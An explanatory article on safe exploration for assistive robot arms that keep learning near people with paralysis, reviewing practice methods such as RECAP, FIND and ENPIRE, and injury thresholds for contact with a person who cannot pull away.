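# Safe exploration when a robot keeps learning by trial and error in an occupied home

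## Why a home robot would explore, and why this user changes the risk

An assistive robot arm is a motorised arm that fetches, feeds or tidies for someone who can no longer do these things with their own arms. It is mounted on a wheelchair, a bedside table or a small wheeled base. Its users include people with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs, often from a spinal cord injury in the neck) and people with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Such an arm could in principle get better by practising in the home where it works. Practising means trying movements whose results nobody knows yet, and researchers call the problem of doing this without causing harm "safe exploration". The problem is harder when the person nearest the robot cannot move out of its way.

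The tasks are small and often intimate. *Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a week in which Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, used a mobile robot to scratch an itch, feed himself, apply lotion, fetch a Red Bull and play cards with his wife. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve days in the home of a 39-year-old man who used a robot to drink from a cup, wipe his face and photograph his aquarium. Both men did most of the steering themselves.

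Feeding arms do more on their own, and they have clear room to improve. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) gave six people with motor impairments a meal each in a cafeteria, office or conference room, and the arm picked up between 65% and 88% of the bites it tried for. Users in earlier research had put the threshold for success at about 80%, according to the University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025). One of the six then ate ten meals with the arm at home over five days. It picked up at least 80% of the bites without his steering it at only five of those meals. The bed tilted differently from day to day, a laptop and a mouth joystick crowded the space near his face, and reflections off his forehead once produced so many false face detections that he had a caregiver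 put a cap on him. Developers could not have reproduced these exact conditions in a factory, which is the basic case for letting a robot learn on site.

### Learning by trial and error

The learned program that turns camera images and joint readings into robot movements is called a policy. In symbols, a policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$, where the state is whatever the sensors register and the action might be "move the gripper two centimetres left". Reinforcement learning improves a policy by letting it act, scoring the results and making well-scored actions more likely. The score is the reward. For a cup-fetching arm, a designer might give 1 when the cup arrives upright with its straw near the user's mouth and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest expected total

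$$J(\pi) = E[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\,]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Whatever the designer leaves out of $r$ has no effect on $J$. An arm that scrapes the user's cheek on the way and still delivers the cup upright earns the full 1.

Suppose the arm has gripped cups from above 100 times and succeeded 80 times, and has tried the handle twice and succeeded once. Gripping from above has the higher average, but two tries are very little evidence. The handle grip might work 95% of the time, or 20%, and the robot has to use it more, and drop some cups, to find out. Trying other actions to learn about them is called exploration, while sticking with the one that has worked best so far is called exploitation. A robot that never explores can stay at an 80% success rate permanently, even if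 the handle grip would work better.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gave an early description of the danger in a list that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes as a commonly cited taxonomy. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a bad exploratory action lowers the score in an Atari game but can crash a real helicopter. Common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid such accidents. Epsilon-greedy takes a completely random action with some small probability $\epsilon$, and R-max favours untried actions because it assumes they give high rewards.

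Amodei and colleagues thought engineers could often rely on hard-coded safety responses, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it comes too near the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Climbing is also nearly always safe for a helicopter. A robot arm holding a straw to somebody's lips has no similarly safe direction, since even backing away may drag a breathing tube or a blanket with it.

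### Movements that nobody has vetted

Exploration puts unfamiliar movements into a room in three ways, and they call for somewhat different precautions.

The simplest way to explore is random variation. The learner adds a little noise to the movement the policy would have made, then checks whether the varied version scored better. The robot that Yang and colleagues used took ten commands a second, so a two-minute attempt would contain 1,200 of them. If the noise on each command follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mm, roughly three commands per attempt will be off by more than 15 mm in any given direction. Successive errors partly cancel and the arm's inertia smooths them, so this matters little over a table, but it might matter a good deal beside an eye.

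A learner may also try out a whole new strategy on purpose. The feeding arm of Nanavati and colleagues does this in a mild form. It has seven ways of spearing food, and it chooses among them with a method called LinUCB, which gives each way a score of the form

$$\text{score}(a) = \theta_a \cdot x + \alpha \sqrt{x^{\top} A_a^{-1} x}$$

Here $x$ describes what the food looks like, $\theta_a$ represents what the system has learned so far about action $a$, and the square root is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as the arm tries that action on similar food. The constant $\alpha$ weights the bonus. The system can therefore choose an action because it expects the action to work or because the arm has hardly tried it.

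A robot has already learned by trial and error beside a paralysed person, under ethical review. The researchers limited the risk by fixing all seven actions in advance (three baseline ways of spearing, a variant of each that tilts the fork back on the way out, and one drawn from human data), adjusting them by hand and giving each motion a force threshold at which it ends. The robot also explores only at the plate, where a poor choice leaves a carrot behind. Letting it invent its own way of bringing the fork to the mouth would be riskier. Amodei and colleagues warned that a coherent but bad strategy, followed for longer, could be "more insidious than mere random actions". Random jitter stays near a path that somebody has checked, whereas an arm testing a short cut across the user's lap goes all the way across.

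Half-trained policies are the least visible of the three. Each update changes numbers inside a neural network, and the same numbers usually affect many movements, so an update that improves the grip on the cup can also shift the arm's path toward the bed. If the robot updates its policy after every ten attempts, 600 attempts produce 60 versions, each used for about twenty minutes of movement before the next replaces it. This risk remains even when the robot is doing a task the user asked for, with all deliberate variation switched off.

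A frozen policy, one that nobody changes after installation, can still make unfamiliar mistakes. Figure, a Californian robotics company, tested a fixed policy called Helix 2.5 on tidying, towel folding and bed making in 30 homes that the robot had never been in. It completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to company figures that have not been independently reviewed, which Gulf News reported in *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* (2026). The failed trials may well have included movements that nobody at Figure foresaw.

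Test results are a better guide to a robot's later behaviour if its policy is frozen than if it keeps learning. If a frozen policy knocks over one cup in fifty during a month of tests in a given room, it will probably continue at about that rate there, and the user and caregivers can plan for it. A learning policy may have changed by the evening, so the test results may no longer apply. A robot that explores on purpose also tends to choose the actions it has the least data on, and self-practice (attempts that nobody has asked for) adds hours of movement to the fetching and feeding that the user wants.

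### What a bystander does without noticing

A fair share of the safety of machines around people probably depends on how people react to them, which isn't in the robot's specification. An able-bodied woman standing at a kitchen counter next to the same arm leans back without thinking when it swings towards her. If it presses against her hip, she feels it and shoves it away, and if it keeps coming, she steps away and hits the stop button.

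The user may have almost no ability to move away from the robot. Someone in a powered wheelchair can perhaps drive off, given a few seconds and a free joystick, but the man in the home feeding study spent every other day in bed. Some people can't even turn their face aside. Nanavati and colleagues mention feeding methods for users who can't move their neck, where the robot has to put the food inside the mouth.

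Being able to feel contact also protects a person. The man in the study by Yang and colleagues had no movement or sensation below his injury, by clinical assessment. During the study, a steering error caused the robot's arm and wrist to touch his torso. He was not harmed; the robot is light, and limits on its motor current stop a joint that meets too much resistance. But a person without sensation may not notice an arm leaning on him, and then cannot report it. ALS mostly spares sensation, so a person with ALS may feel the pressure but be unable to do anything about it.

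The ability to stop the robot varies most from user to user. Nanavati and colleagues mounted an accessible stop button where the user could press it and added a pause control to the phone or tablet. These help, but participants who relied on voice control or a mouth joystick could not use those controls while talking or chewing, which people do for most of a meal. In the twelve-day study, the physical stop button was on the robot's head, for a researcher or caregiver to press. The user gave commands through muscle signals in his forearms, and the system waited 240 to 440 milliseconds before accepting one. A robot arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second travels 6 to 11 cm in that time, before it begins to brake.

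Steering a robot by hand also provides a safeguard that is lost when the robot practises on its own. In that study's room-to-room navigation mode, the robot advanced only while the user kept giving a command, so it would in effect stop if the user fell asleep or had a spasm. A robot practising on its own keeps going by default until someone intervenes.

Much of the point of the robot is to let the caregiver leave the room. During the home feeding study, one caregiver did laundry while the man ate. In the studies, a researcher was always there to intervene, but requiring a caregiver to stand by in the same way would take away part of the robot's benefit.

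### Home robots in late 2026

Companies now selling home robots also rely on people, though remotely. Robots are not yet deployed commercially for most household tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026), and existing services mix autonomy with remote control. In the summer of 2026, Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began sending humanoid robots to clean homes in a pilot open to 1,000 households (CBS News, *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, 2026). Operators at the company's headquarters receive a stream of the robot's every move and steer it from there, according to MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026).

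By November the company had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. Its cofounder said the robot could vacuum and mop without human help, but a pilot still had to perform the motions for bed making and laundry, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). On one visit the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

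The cleaning is cheap because the home also supplies training data. According to MarketWatch, Tau keeps unblurred footage indefinitely to train future models unless the customer asks for deletion. 1X has a similar arrangement for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid available for pre-order. If NEO has not learned a job, the owner can book a session in which an employee guides it remotely. The session helps train the model, though *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* (smartmania.cz) adds that sharing data is optional.

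In these accounts, robots learn from human pilots who choose the movements, and the company trains the next version somewhere else. This is much safer than trial and error in the living room, although a new version still brings a changed policy into the home. The arrangements also rely on the customer being able to walk into another room. Both Tau and 1X let the owner keep the robot out of the bedroom, but someone who spends every other day in bed needs the robot to work there.

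### A running case

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off. A robot arm stands beside the bed of a woman with tetraplegia and fetches her cup. Its effective mass, the mass with which it acts at the point of contact, varies with its posture and direction of motion, and is 4 kg in the posture it uses near her. She asks for the cup 20 times a day and the arm succeeds 80% of the time, so four times a day she has to wait for someone to come. If 600 practice attempts of two minutes each raised the success rate to 90%, she would have to wait only twice a day. How much a real robot would gain from practice has to be measured.

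Exploring adds 20 hours of movement, not counting resets (putting the cup and the arm back for another attempt). If each requested fetch also takes about two minutes, that is as much movement as a month of ordinary use.

If the arm succeeds in 85% of its practice attempts on average, 90 of them will fail. The practice spares her two failures a day, so after 45 days it will have prevented as many failures as it caused. But the failures differ in severity. When a request fails, she has to wait for her drink. When a practice attempt fails, the result is a wet floor if she is in another room, but if the gripper is passing over her chest, it could injure her, and she could not fend it off or, perhaps, feel the injury.

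## How robots practise on real hardware, and what they gain

The example of the woman with the cup used an invented figure, half as many failures after 600 attempts, but researchers have measured gains of about that size on real robot arms. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied RECAP, a training method that the robotics company Physical Intelligence published in November 2025, to two-armed robots that folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. On the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write that reinforcement learning from deployment has recently become practical at scale.

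RECAP starts from a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, here joint positions and gripper commands sent 50 times a second. Physical Intelligence had trained the network on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, so practice refined a network that could already do much of the job.

### One round of practice

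Most of these systems repeat the same cycle. A person or program picks a task, and the robot attempts it. A judge decides whether the attempt worked, and the scene goes back to a usable state. A training program then estimates which actions helped and updates the policy.

In RECAP, people pick the task, give the network demonstrations of it, and do the resets. The robot works alone during some attempts, while in others an expert operator watches and takes over the arms by remote control when something goes wrong. Raters judge each attempt on several measures of quality, which the researchers combine into a single label of success or failure.

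A label at the end of a ten-minute attempt says little about which of some 30,000 commands made the difference. To find out, RECAP turns the label into a reward for every step:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. In a successful attempt, the rewards from any moment onward add up to minus the number of steps left. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict this total from the camera images and joint readings $o_t$. The training program can then compare what happened with what the value function predicted, using a quantity called the advantage:

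$$A_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Amin and colleagues set $N$ to 50, about one second of movement. Suppose the value function predicts 3,000 more steps when the gripper is approaching a cup. Fifty steps later, the gripper has closed on the handle and the prediction is down to 2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50, so the movement saved 50 steps compared with the original prediction. If the gripper had knocked the cup sideways and the prediction had risen to 3,100, the advantage would be −150.

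The program marks each moment of practice as better or worse than a threshold, which the researchers usually choose so that about 40% of the data counts as better. The mark is a short piece of text in the network's input, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The network learns to reproduce everything the robot did, good and bad, with the matching mark attached. When the robot goes back to work, the operators set the mark to positive. Failed attempts are useful because they teach the network what the negative mark means. Human corrections always get the positive mark because the researchers assume that experts correct well.

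This reward favours speed. Each step subtracts 1, whether the arm is moving freely or pressing on somebody. A rater who saw the arm hit a person could fail the whole attempt, but a light scrape that nobody noticed would improve the score if it saved time. With the T-shirts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, the researchers raised the threshold until only about 10% of the data counted as better, which pushed the policy harder toward its quickest movements. They could also have strengthened the preference for positive actions when running the robot, but they report that high settings can cause overly aggressive motions, so they relied mainly on the threshold.

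RECAP does very little deliberate exploration. Amin and colleagues describe it as largely greedy, with new behaviour coming from randomness in the policy and from the operators' corrections. They list this as something to improve, but it is fairly good news for a robot beside a bed because it suggests that large gains are possible without having the arm try wild movements. This approach does depend on a starting policy that already acts sensibly.

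Human corrections alone were not enough. Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts an attempt, and that even experts cannot use corrections to improve subtle things such as overall speed. As the T-shirt policy became nearly as fast as its human teacher, useful corrections became hard to give, so the researchers relied on the robot's unaided attempts. A home robot that practised only with a person correcting it might therefore improve less.

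### What the attempts bought

Practice took between 600 and about 1,900 attempts per task.

| Task in RECAP | Unaided attempts | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 over two rounds | None | Success above 90% after one round, 50% more completions per hour after two |
| Eleven kinds of laundry | 450 | 287 | More than twice the completions per hour, about half the failures |
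| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | More than twice the completions per hour, about half the failures |
| Cardboard boxes | 1,200 over two rounds | 720 over two rounds | Twice the completions per hour after the second round |

The 843 espresso attempts would have taken 47 robot-hours if each had used its full 200 seconds, and the box attempts would have taken 320 robot-hours at ten minutes each. Amin and colleagues spread the T-shirt work over four robots and the box work over three, whereas a household has one robot, which also has to fetch things.

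The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round and rose well above its starting point only after the second. In a home, a user would have had to live with the slower version while the robot collected the next several hundred attempts.

It is also somewhat unclear how much the robots did without human help. In one test, the researchers tried to remove a single bad habit, folding a T-shirt with its collar face down. The main text reports 97% success after two rounds of 600 attempts with no human corrections, but the appendix lists about 1,000 unaided attempts and 658 with corrections for the same test. The appendix also describes the 600 unaided box attempts per round as demonstrations. The robots clearly improved, but these figures may not be a reliable guide for planning unsupervised practice.

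### Updating the policy during a session

RECAP works in batches. The robots collect several hundred attempts, the researchers retrain the policy, and the robots start again with the new version. Each retraining starts from the original pretrained network, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift. Because the policy changes only between batches, somebody could test each new version before it is used near a person. Amin and colleagues chose batches for convenience and regard continuous updating as a promising next step.

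Online methods shorten or remove that pause. One is HIL-SERL, whose first three letters stand for "human in the loop". In its design, the robot keeps collecting data while a separate process trains the policy. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) based the reinforcement learning software in *ENPIRE* on this design. Their version stores human corrections separately and includes some in every training batch. According to *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), RL Token, from April 2026, speeds up learning by using a VLA's internal representation of a scene as the input to a reinforcement learner.

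Fang and colleagues' own system, FIND, learns online and leaves the VLA itself frozen. A small second network adds a correction to each command:

$$a_t = \text{clip}\left(a_t^{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta a_t\right)$$

Here $a_t^{\text{base}}$ is the frozen model's command, $\Delta a_t$ is the learned correction, and $\alpha$ limits the correction's size. The correction starts at zero, so at first the arm behaves exactly as before. Another network, the critic, estimates how well each version of the command will work. The arm uses the corrected command only if its estimate is higher than the original's by a set margin, and otherwise uses the original.

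For a home, this seems better than retraining a whole network, because $\alpha$ limits how far any single command can stray from a tested policy. Many small departures in a row might still take the arm somewhere new. The critic offers less protection than it appears to because it was trained only on whether tasks succeeded, so a correction that improves the grip but brings the elbow closer to the user's face would still score well.

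The arm receives new versions of the correction during the session, without a person approving them. If the arm gets more than 2,000 control steps ahead of the training process, it finishes its attempt and waits, so that the data and the policy don't drift too far apart.

### Robots that choose their own practice

FIND also chooses what to practise. The robot is a single Franka arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. Its eight tasks form four pairs that undo each other, such as hanging the mug up and taking it off, so the end of one attempt can serve as the start of another. This removes most resets. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, looks at the table and picks out which tasks are possible. The program then weights each possible task by

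$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\ 1 - \hat{p}_i)$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at task $i$, and the small number $\epsilon$ keeps even well-learned tasks in the rotation.

Suppose the arm opens the drawer 90% of the time, hangs the mug 70% of the time and stacks the cubes 40% of the time. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it spends 60% of its practice on stacking, and 46% of all attempts fail, compared with 33% if it divided its time equally. Fang and colleagues found much slower improvement without this focus on weaknesses, but it also leads to more attempts in which objects fall and the arm ends up in odd positions.

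The same vision-language model judges success by comparing pictures taken before and after the attempt. Its judgments matched human labels on all 100 pairs in a test. But FIND has no program for detecting harm. If the arm brushed a sleeping person's hand before hanging up the mug, the two pictures would show only that the mug had moved to its hook.

The average success rate across the eight tasks and five separate runs rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people. In one representative run, the arm made 456 attempts in six hours. On 30 occasions a person had to step in before practice could continue: 21 times the arm had dropped something in an awkward position, seven times objects had become hard to separate, and twice something had left the arm's reach. The longest stretch without help lasted 48 minutes.

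A user who cannot pick up a cup would need a caregiver for these interventions. At FIND's rate, 600 practice attempts would need about 40 caregiver visits. In the cup example, practice eventually prevents two failed fetches a day, and so saves two visits a day, which would make up for those 40 visits about 20 days after practice ended. If a person had to reset every attempt by hand, as in RECAP, it would take 300 days. FIND's rate is probably optimistic for a bedroom, where a dropped cup can roll under the bed.

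ENPIRE reduces human involvement further. Xiao and colleagues set up eight stations, each with two arms and a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software. Once for each task, people help the agents build limits on where and how the robot may move, an automatic test of success, and an automatic reset. The agents then run experiments, read the results and rewrite the training code without a person approving each step. They cannot change the limits, the success test or the reset.

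Learning to insert a pin into a 4 mm hole took more than an hour and a half with one robot and about 40 minutes with eight. The agents reached 99% success on several tasks, but each trial allowed eight retries. If each try had an independent 45% chance of working, eight tries would still give 99%. Xiao and colleagues point out that their tries are not independent, because the robot can learn from the failure it has just seen, so this calculation only illustrates how many misses a 99% success rate can include. Eight tries at inserting a pin do no harm, but a user would probably want an arm wiping her eye to stop well before the eighth.

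If the arm exceeds its movement limits, the attempt ends as a failure and a reset starts. The gripper's force is also limited, so a bad grasp makes it stall. Xiao and colleagues call this essential because nobody is there to intervene, and they want to prevent damage to grippers, parts and fixtures. An automatic reset is reasonable at an empty station but more questionable in a bedroom, because after a collision the arm starts moving again without anyone checking what it hit.

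### A clean-up robot over 104 runs

The tasks so far took place mostly at fixed stations. *RoboRSI* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a wheeled robot with one arm, which is closer to a home helper. It searches a floor for objects, picks them up and carries them to the right bins. The robot made 104 practice runs over 24 hours of operation, about 14 minutes per run.

RoboRSI uses four language-model agents instead of reinforcement learning. The agents plan the work, carry it out, diagnose failures and rewrite the code for individual skills, such as grasping or placing an object. Each fix changes the code for the skill at fault, which makes it easier to inspect than an update to a neural network, but it still affects every task that uses that skill.

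Wen and colleagues chart ten selected runs. In the earliest, the robot put away nothing. In later runs it placed several objects, and in some it finished the job and returned to its dock. In a run after those, it placed only one object. In a final demonstration it put away all five objects in one scene and all four in another, with no manual correction while it cleaned.

In run 25, the robot held a wrapper over the correct bin but never let go, because a movement had missed its tolerance and the program ran out of retries. In run 33, it finished still holding its second object. The base camera showed the destination bucket only at the edge of the picture, while the hand camera showed the whole bucket, and one part of the program rejected the destination that another part had identified. Both failures were fairly harmless, at least for a wrapper on a clear floor, but it would be more dangerous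 if an arm ran out of retries while resting across someone's chest.

The agents tested both fixes before using them by replaying the four most recent runs offline and repeating older tests. This kind of check could catch a new version that breaks something the robot used to do well, but it could not show how a movement absent from the recorded runs would affect a person.

RoboRSI also checks the scene with fresh camera images before it treats a step as done. In simulated tests, about two thirds of the failures of OpenETA, a competing system, came from declaring a task finished too early, typically because a software tool had reported that the gripper had opened, compared with 10% to 14% of RoboRSI's failures. A robot that accepts false successes will also practise the wrong thing, so how well it judges success limits what practice can achieve.

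### Who was near the robots

For a user who cannot move away, the arrangements around the robot matter as much as the gains.

| Study | Practice | Failures reported | Scene reset | People present | What ended or interrupted an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | 600 to 1,920 attempts per task | Success rates of the trained policies | By people | Operators, watching some attempts | An operator taking over, or the end of the attempt |
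| Fang and colleagues | 456 attempts in one six-hour run | 30 attempts that needed a person to fix the scene | Mostly unnecessary | Someone to fix the scene | The end of the attempt |
| Xiao and colleagues | About 40 minutes to five hours per task, depending on fleet size | Success rates with retries | Automatic | Nobody needed after set-up | Breaking a movement limit |
| Wen and colleagues | 104 runs in 24 hours | Ten selected runs | To a common layout before every run | Staff, who confirmed each placement | Running out of retries, in run 25 |

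Neither Amin and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues mention a stop button or how far away people stood. Whoever separated FIND's cubes had to reach into the arm's workspace, but could presumably choose when to do so and pull back. The box-folding robots worked in a real factory, and one laundry robot folded clothes in a new home for over two hours. The home session demonstrated a trained policy, so it is weaker evidence about what happens while a policy is still learning.

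The people around the robots in these studies were operators, raters and staff, and no study describes a robot practising freely beside a disabled person. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, list harm to people who share the workspace among the reasons why trial and error has more serious drawbacks in the physical world than in software. They also find that humans still largely drive robots' improvement, which fits the amount of labelling, resetting and watching in the table.

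The feeding arm that Nanavati and colleagues tested, which has seven fixed ways of spearing food, comes closest. Its learning loop is much shorter than RECAP's. The result of each choice is clear within seconds, there is no long chain of movements to divide the credit among, and the next bite is the next attempt.

Its exploration also fades at a predictable rate. With only one kind of food, and the usual starting values for its learning method, the bonus for uncertainty after $n$ tries of an action is

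$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is here the weight on uncertainty. The bonus halves after three tries and falls to a tenth after 99. A new food with a different appearance can raise it again, but it does not add any new motions.

A VLA issues 50 commands a second and has no fixed list of motions. Each command can differ slightly from anything the arm has done before, and the result of an attempt may not be known for minutes. The feeding study is therefore only weak evidence that a disabled person would be safe next to a robot that works out its own motions.

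## How contact injures a person who cannot pull away

A bump from a robot arm may leave no mark on a hand hanging in the air but cut a hand lying on a table. Neither RECAP's reward nor FIND's critic reflects this difference. Engineers who set safety limits do consider it, classifying contacts by how long they last and whether the body part can move away.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) divides a contact into two phases by duration, following ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot installations. The first half second is the transient phase, in which the force rises quickly to a peak and falls again. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), Han, Park and colleagues swung a metal pendulum against the upper arms and thighs of 37 men, and the force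 peaked on average about 29 to 41 milliseconds after first touch. The robot that Thumm and colleagues used reacts to contact within about 100 milliseconds, by which time the peak has often passed. The force of the first blow therefore depends largely on the arm's speed and effective mass before contact.

Pressure that remains after half a second belongs to the quasi-static phase. A quick reaction helps in this phase because the robot arm can stop pushing or back off. An able-bodied person usually ends the phase by pulling away, but a user who cannot pull away depends on the robot or a caregiver to end it.

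The other division is between constrained contact, in which the robot traps a body part against something else, and unconstrained contact, in which the body part is free to move. According to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots. Elementary mechanics explains part of the danger. If an arm of effective mass $m_r$ meets a body part of mass $m_h$ at relative speed $v$, the energy available to squash the tissue is

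$$E = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_r m_h}{m_r + m_h}\,v^2$$

A free hand has an effective mass of about 0.6 kg, according to the ISO figures. When a 4 kg arm hits it, the arm pushes the hand along, and only about 13% of the arm's energy can go into the tissue. If the hand and forearm move together, at 2.6 kg, the share is 39%. A hand on a hard table can't move, so it behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, and the share is 100%.

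### Headrests, trays and mattresses

In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024), Kirschner, Yang and colleagues point out that constrained contact can happen only in certain parts of a robot's workspace, and that designers can keep the robot out of them. This is reasonable in a factory, but in a bedroom those parts include wherever the user's body is. Her head rests against a headrest or pillow, her hand on a tray and her back on a mattress, so a robot arm coming down on any of them presses it against that surface.

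Thumm and colleagues recorded six people stacking blocks, solving puzzles and driving screws within reach of a robot, and found that most of the possible contacts were unconstrained. This result is hard to apply to someone who cannot pull away, because the people in the study were upright and could move their arms.

Not every contact with a person in bed clamps her, and whether it does depends partly on the direction the robot is moving. Thumm and colleagues rule out clamping if the gap between the robot and the surface is wider than the body part, or if every relevant point on the robot is moving away from the surface. An arm lifting a cup off the user's chest can't trap her against the mattress. A sideways sweep may just push her hand along the tray, at least until the hand reaches the rim or a strap.

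A soft support, such as a pillow, reduces the initial impact more than the sustained pressure that follows, while a hard tray reduces neither. At 0.25 metres per second, an arm travels at most 1 cm in the 40 milliseconds before the force peaks. If the pillow gives way easily over that distance, the user's head should move almost as freely as an unsupported head during the impact. But the pillow pushes back harder as it compresses, and an arm that keeps moving will hold her head against it. The injury experiments on hands tested only the extremes, a specimen that swings freely and one on a hard base, so it is safer to assume that a supported body part is constrained unless measurements show otherwise.

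A robot can also clamp a person with no furniture involved, when two segments of its arm close on a wrist like scissors. Thumm and colleagues call this self-constrained contact. Someone able to pull her wrist away would often have time to do so.

### Energy limits and the speeds they permit

Thumm and colleagues list how much energy a robot may have when it touches each part of the body. The blunt limits come from the final draft of the ISO standard and are the same for constrained and unconstrained contact. The limits for edged tools on the hand come from experiments on pig tissue. A limit $T$ translates into a maximum speed through the formula for kinetic energy:

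$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2T}{m}}$$

In the running case, the arm beside the woman's bed has an effective mass of 4 kg.

| Contact | Limit | Basis | Maximum speed at 4 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt part against the face | 0.11 J | ISO | 0.23 m/s |
| Blunt part against the hand | 0.49 J | ISO | 0.49 m/s |
| Blunt part against the chest | 1.6 J | ISO | 0.89 m/s |
| Edged tool against a free hand | 0.375 J | Pig tissue | 0.43 m/s |
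| Edged tool against a trapped hand | 0.02 J | Pig tissue | 0.10 m/s |

The draft standard also has a "reduced speed" mode, which treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. At that speed, a 4 kg arm has 0.125 J of kinetic energy, slightly more than the face limit and about six times the limit for an edged tool on a trapped hand. Staying within these limits at that speed would require an effective mass below 3.5 kg near the face and below 0.64 kg with the edged tool. These figures support the argument by Thumm and colleagues that reduced speed does not guarantee safety for heavy robots or sharp tools.

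The 4 kg figure is realistic. Their own robot had an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the point of contact, and Kirschner and colleagues give 3 to 6 kg for a Franka arm, the make that FIND used. This range is a particular problem for a robot that explores, because trying a new posture can raise its effective mass. At 6 kg, the face limit falls to 0.19 m/s, so a speed that was acceptable on the usual path may be too fast on the new one.

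At 0.10 m/s, the arm would take five seconds to cover the last half metre instead of two. That delay would not matter much on an ordinary request, but it adds up over hundreds of practice attempts, which would make it tempting to raise the speed.

### What the pig experiments measured

The 0.02 J figure comes from drop tests by Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*. They dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kg onto pigs' dew claws, small toes at the back of the foot that resemble human fingers. The "edge" was the corner of a tetrahedron, which is closer to the point of a tool than to a knife blade. They made 351 impacts on dew claws and 117 on chicken drumsticks, with only three repeats per setting, too few for statistical conclusions.

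In a follow-up test of the approach on a real robot, an arm with an effective mass of 1.5 kg drove a screwdriver at 0.1 m/s into dew claws held against a wall. Sixteen hits left eight imprints and no open wounds. Each hit carried only about 0.0075 J, so the result is reassuring about very slow contact but doesn't test the 0.02 J limit.

To test impacts on hands that are free to move, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues hung the pig tissue on one pendulum and struck it with another 720 times, at speeds up to about 2 m/s. Of these impacts, 333 cut the skin. Almost none did below 0.5 m/s, except that the pointed impactor still cut the skin in 16.7% of its impacts when the pendulum carrying the tissue had the mass of a whole arm. The limit of 0.375 J corresponds to 3 kg moving at 0.5 m/s, which is near the bottom of the range they tested, and it doesn't guarantee that an impact will be harmless.

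Freedom to recoil clearly helps a great deal, but estimates of how much vary. Thumm and colleagues write that critical skin injuries occur at speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the hand is free. However, their energy limits for sharp shapes are 8 to 40 times higher for a free hand than for one that cannot recoil, which corresponds to only about 3 to 6 times the speed. Kirschner and colleagues claim only that the masses and speeds that cause injury are more than twice as high when recoil is possible. Even the lowest of these figures is a good reason to treat a hand on a tray differently from a hand in the air.

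Robots also brush past people. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, made 1,080 glancing impacts on pig feet that were free to swing. The impactor broke or scraped the skin, or injured a tendon, in 11% of impacts at 45 degrees and 19% at 70 degrees. Direct hits at 90 degrees were worse, causing damage at less than half the energy. The sharpest impactor caused some cuts even at the lowest settings, so its true injury threshold may be lower than the one in the database.

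That database sets its thresholds at the 5th percentile of the energies at which injuries occurred, so some injuries happened below them. Kirschner and colleagues also expect human limits to be no higher than those of pigs. Human limits might well be lower, because slaughterhouses heat-treat pig skin, which toughens it.

### Limits measured on healthy people

The ISO limits for blunt contact are based instead on the point at which healthy people begin to feel pain. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) describe most of the force and pressure limits in an earlier ISO document as preliminary. They tested 112 volunteers to replace those limits. In the pinching tests, a machine slowly pressed a rod into the volunteer's body until the volunteer felt slight pain and triggered a hand switch, which made the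 rod spring back. In the impact tests, a pendulum struck the volunteer harder each time until the volunteer reported pain.

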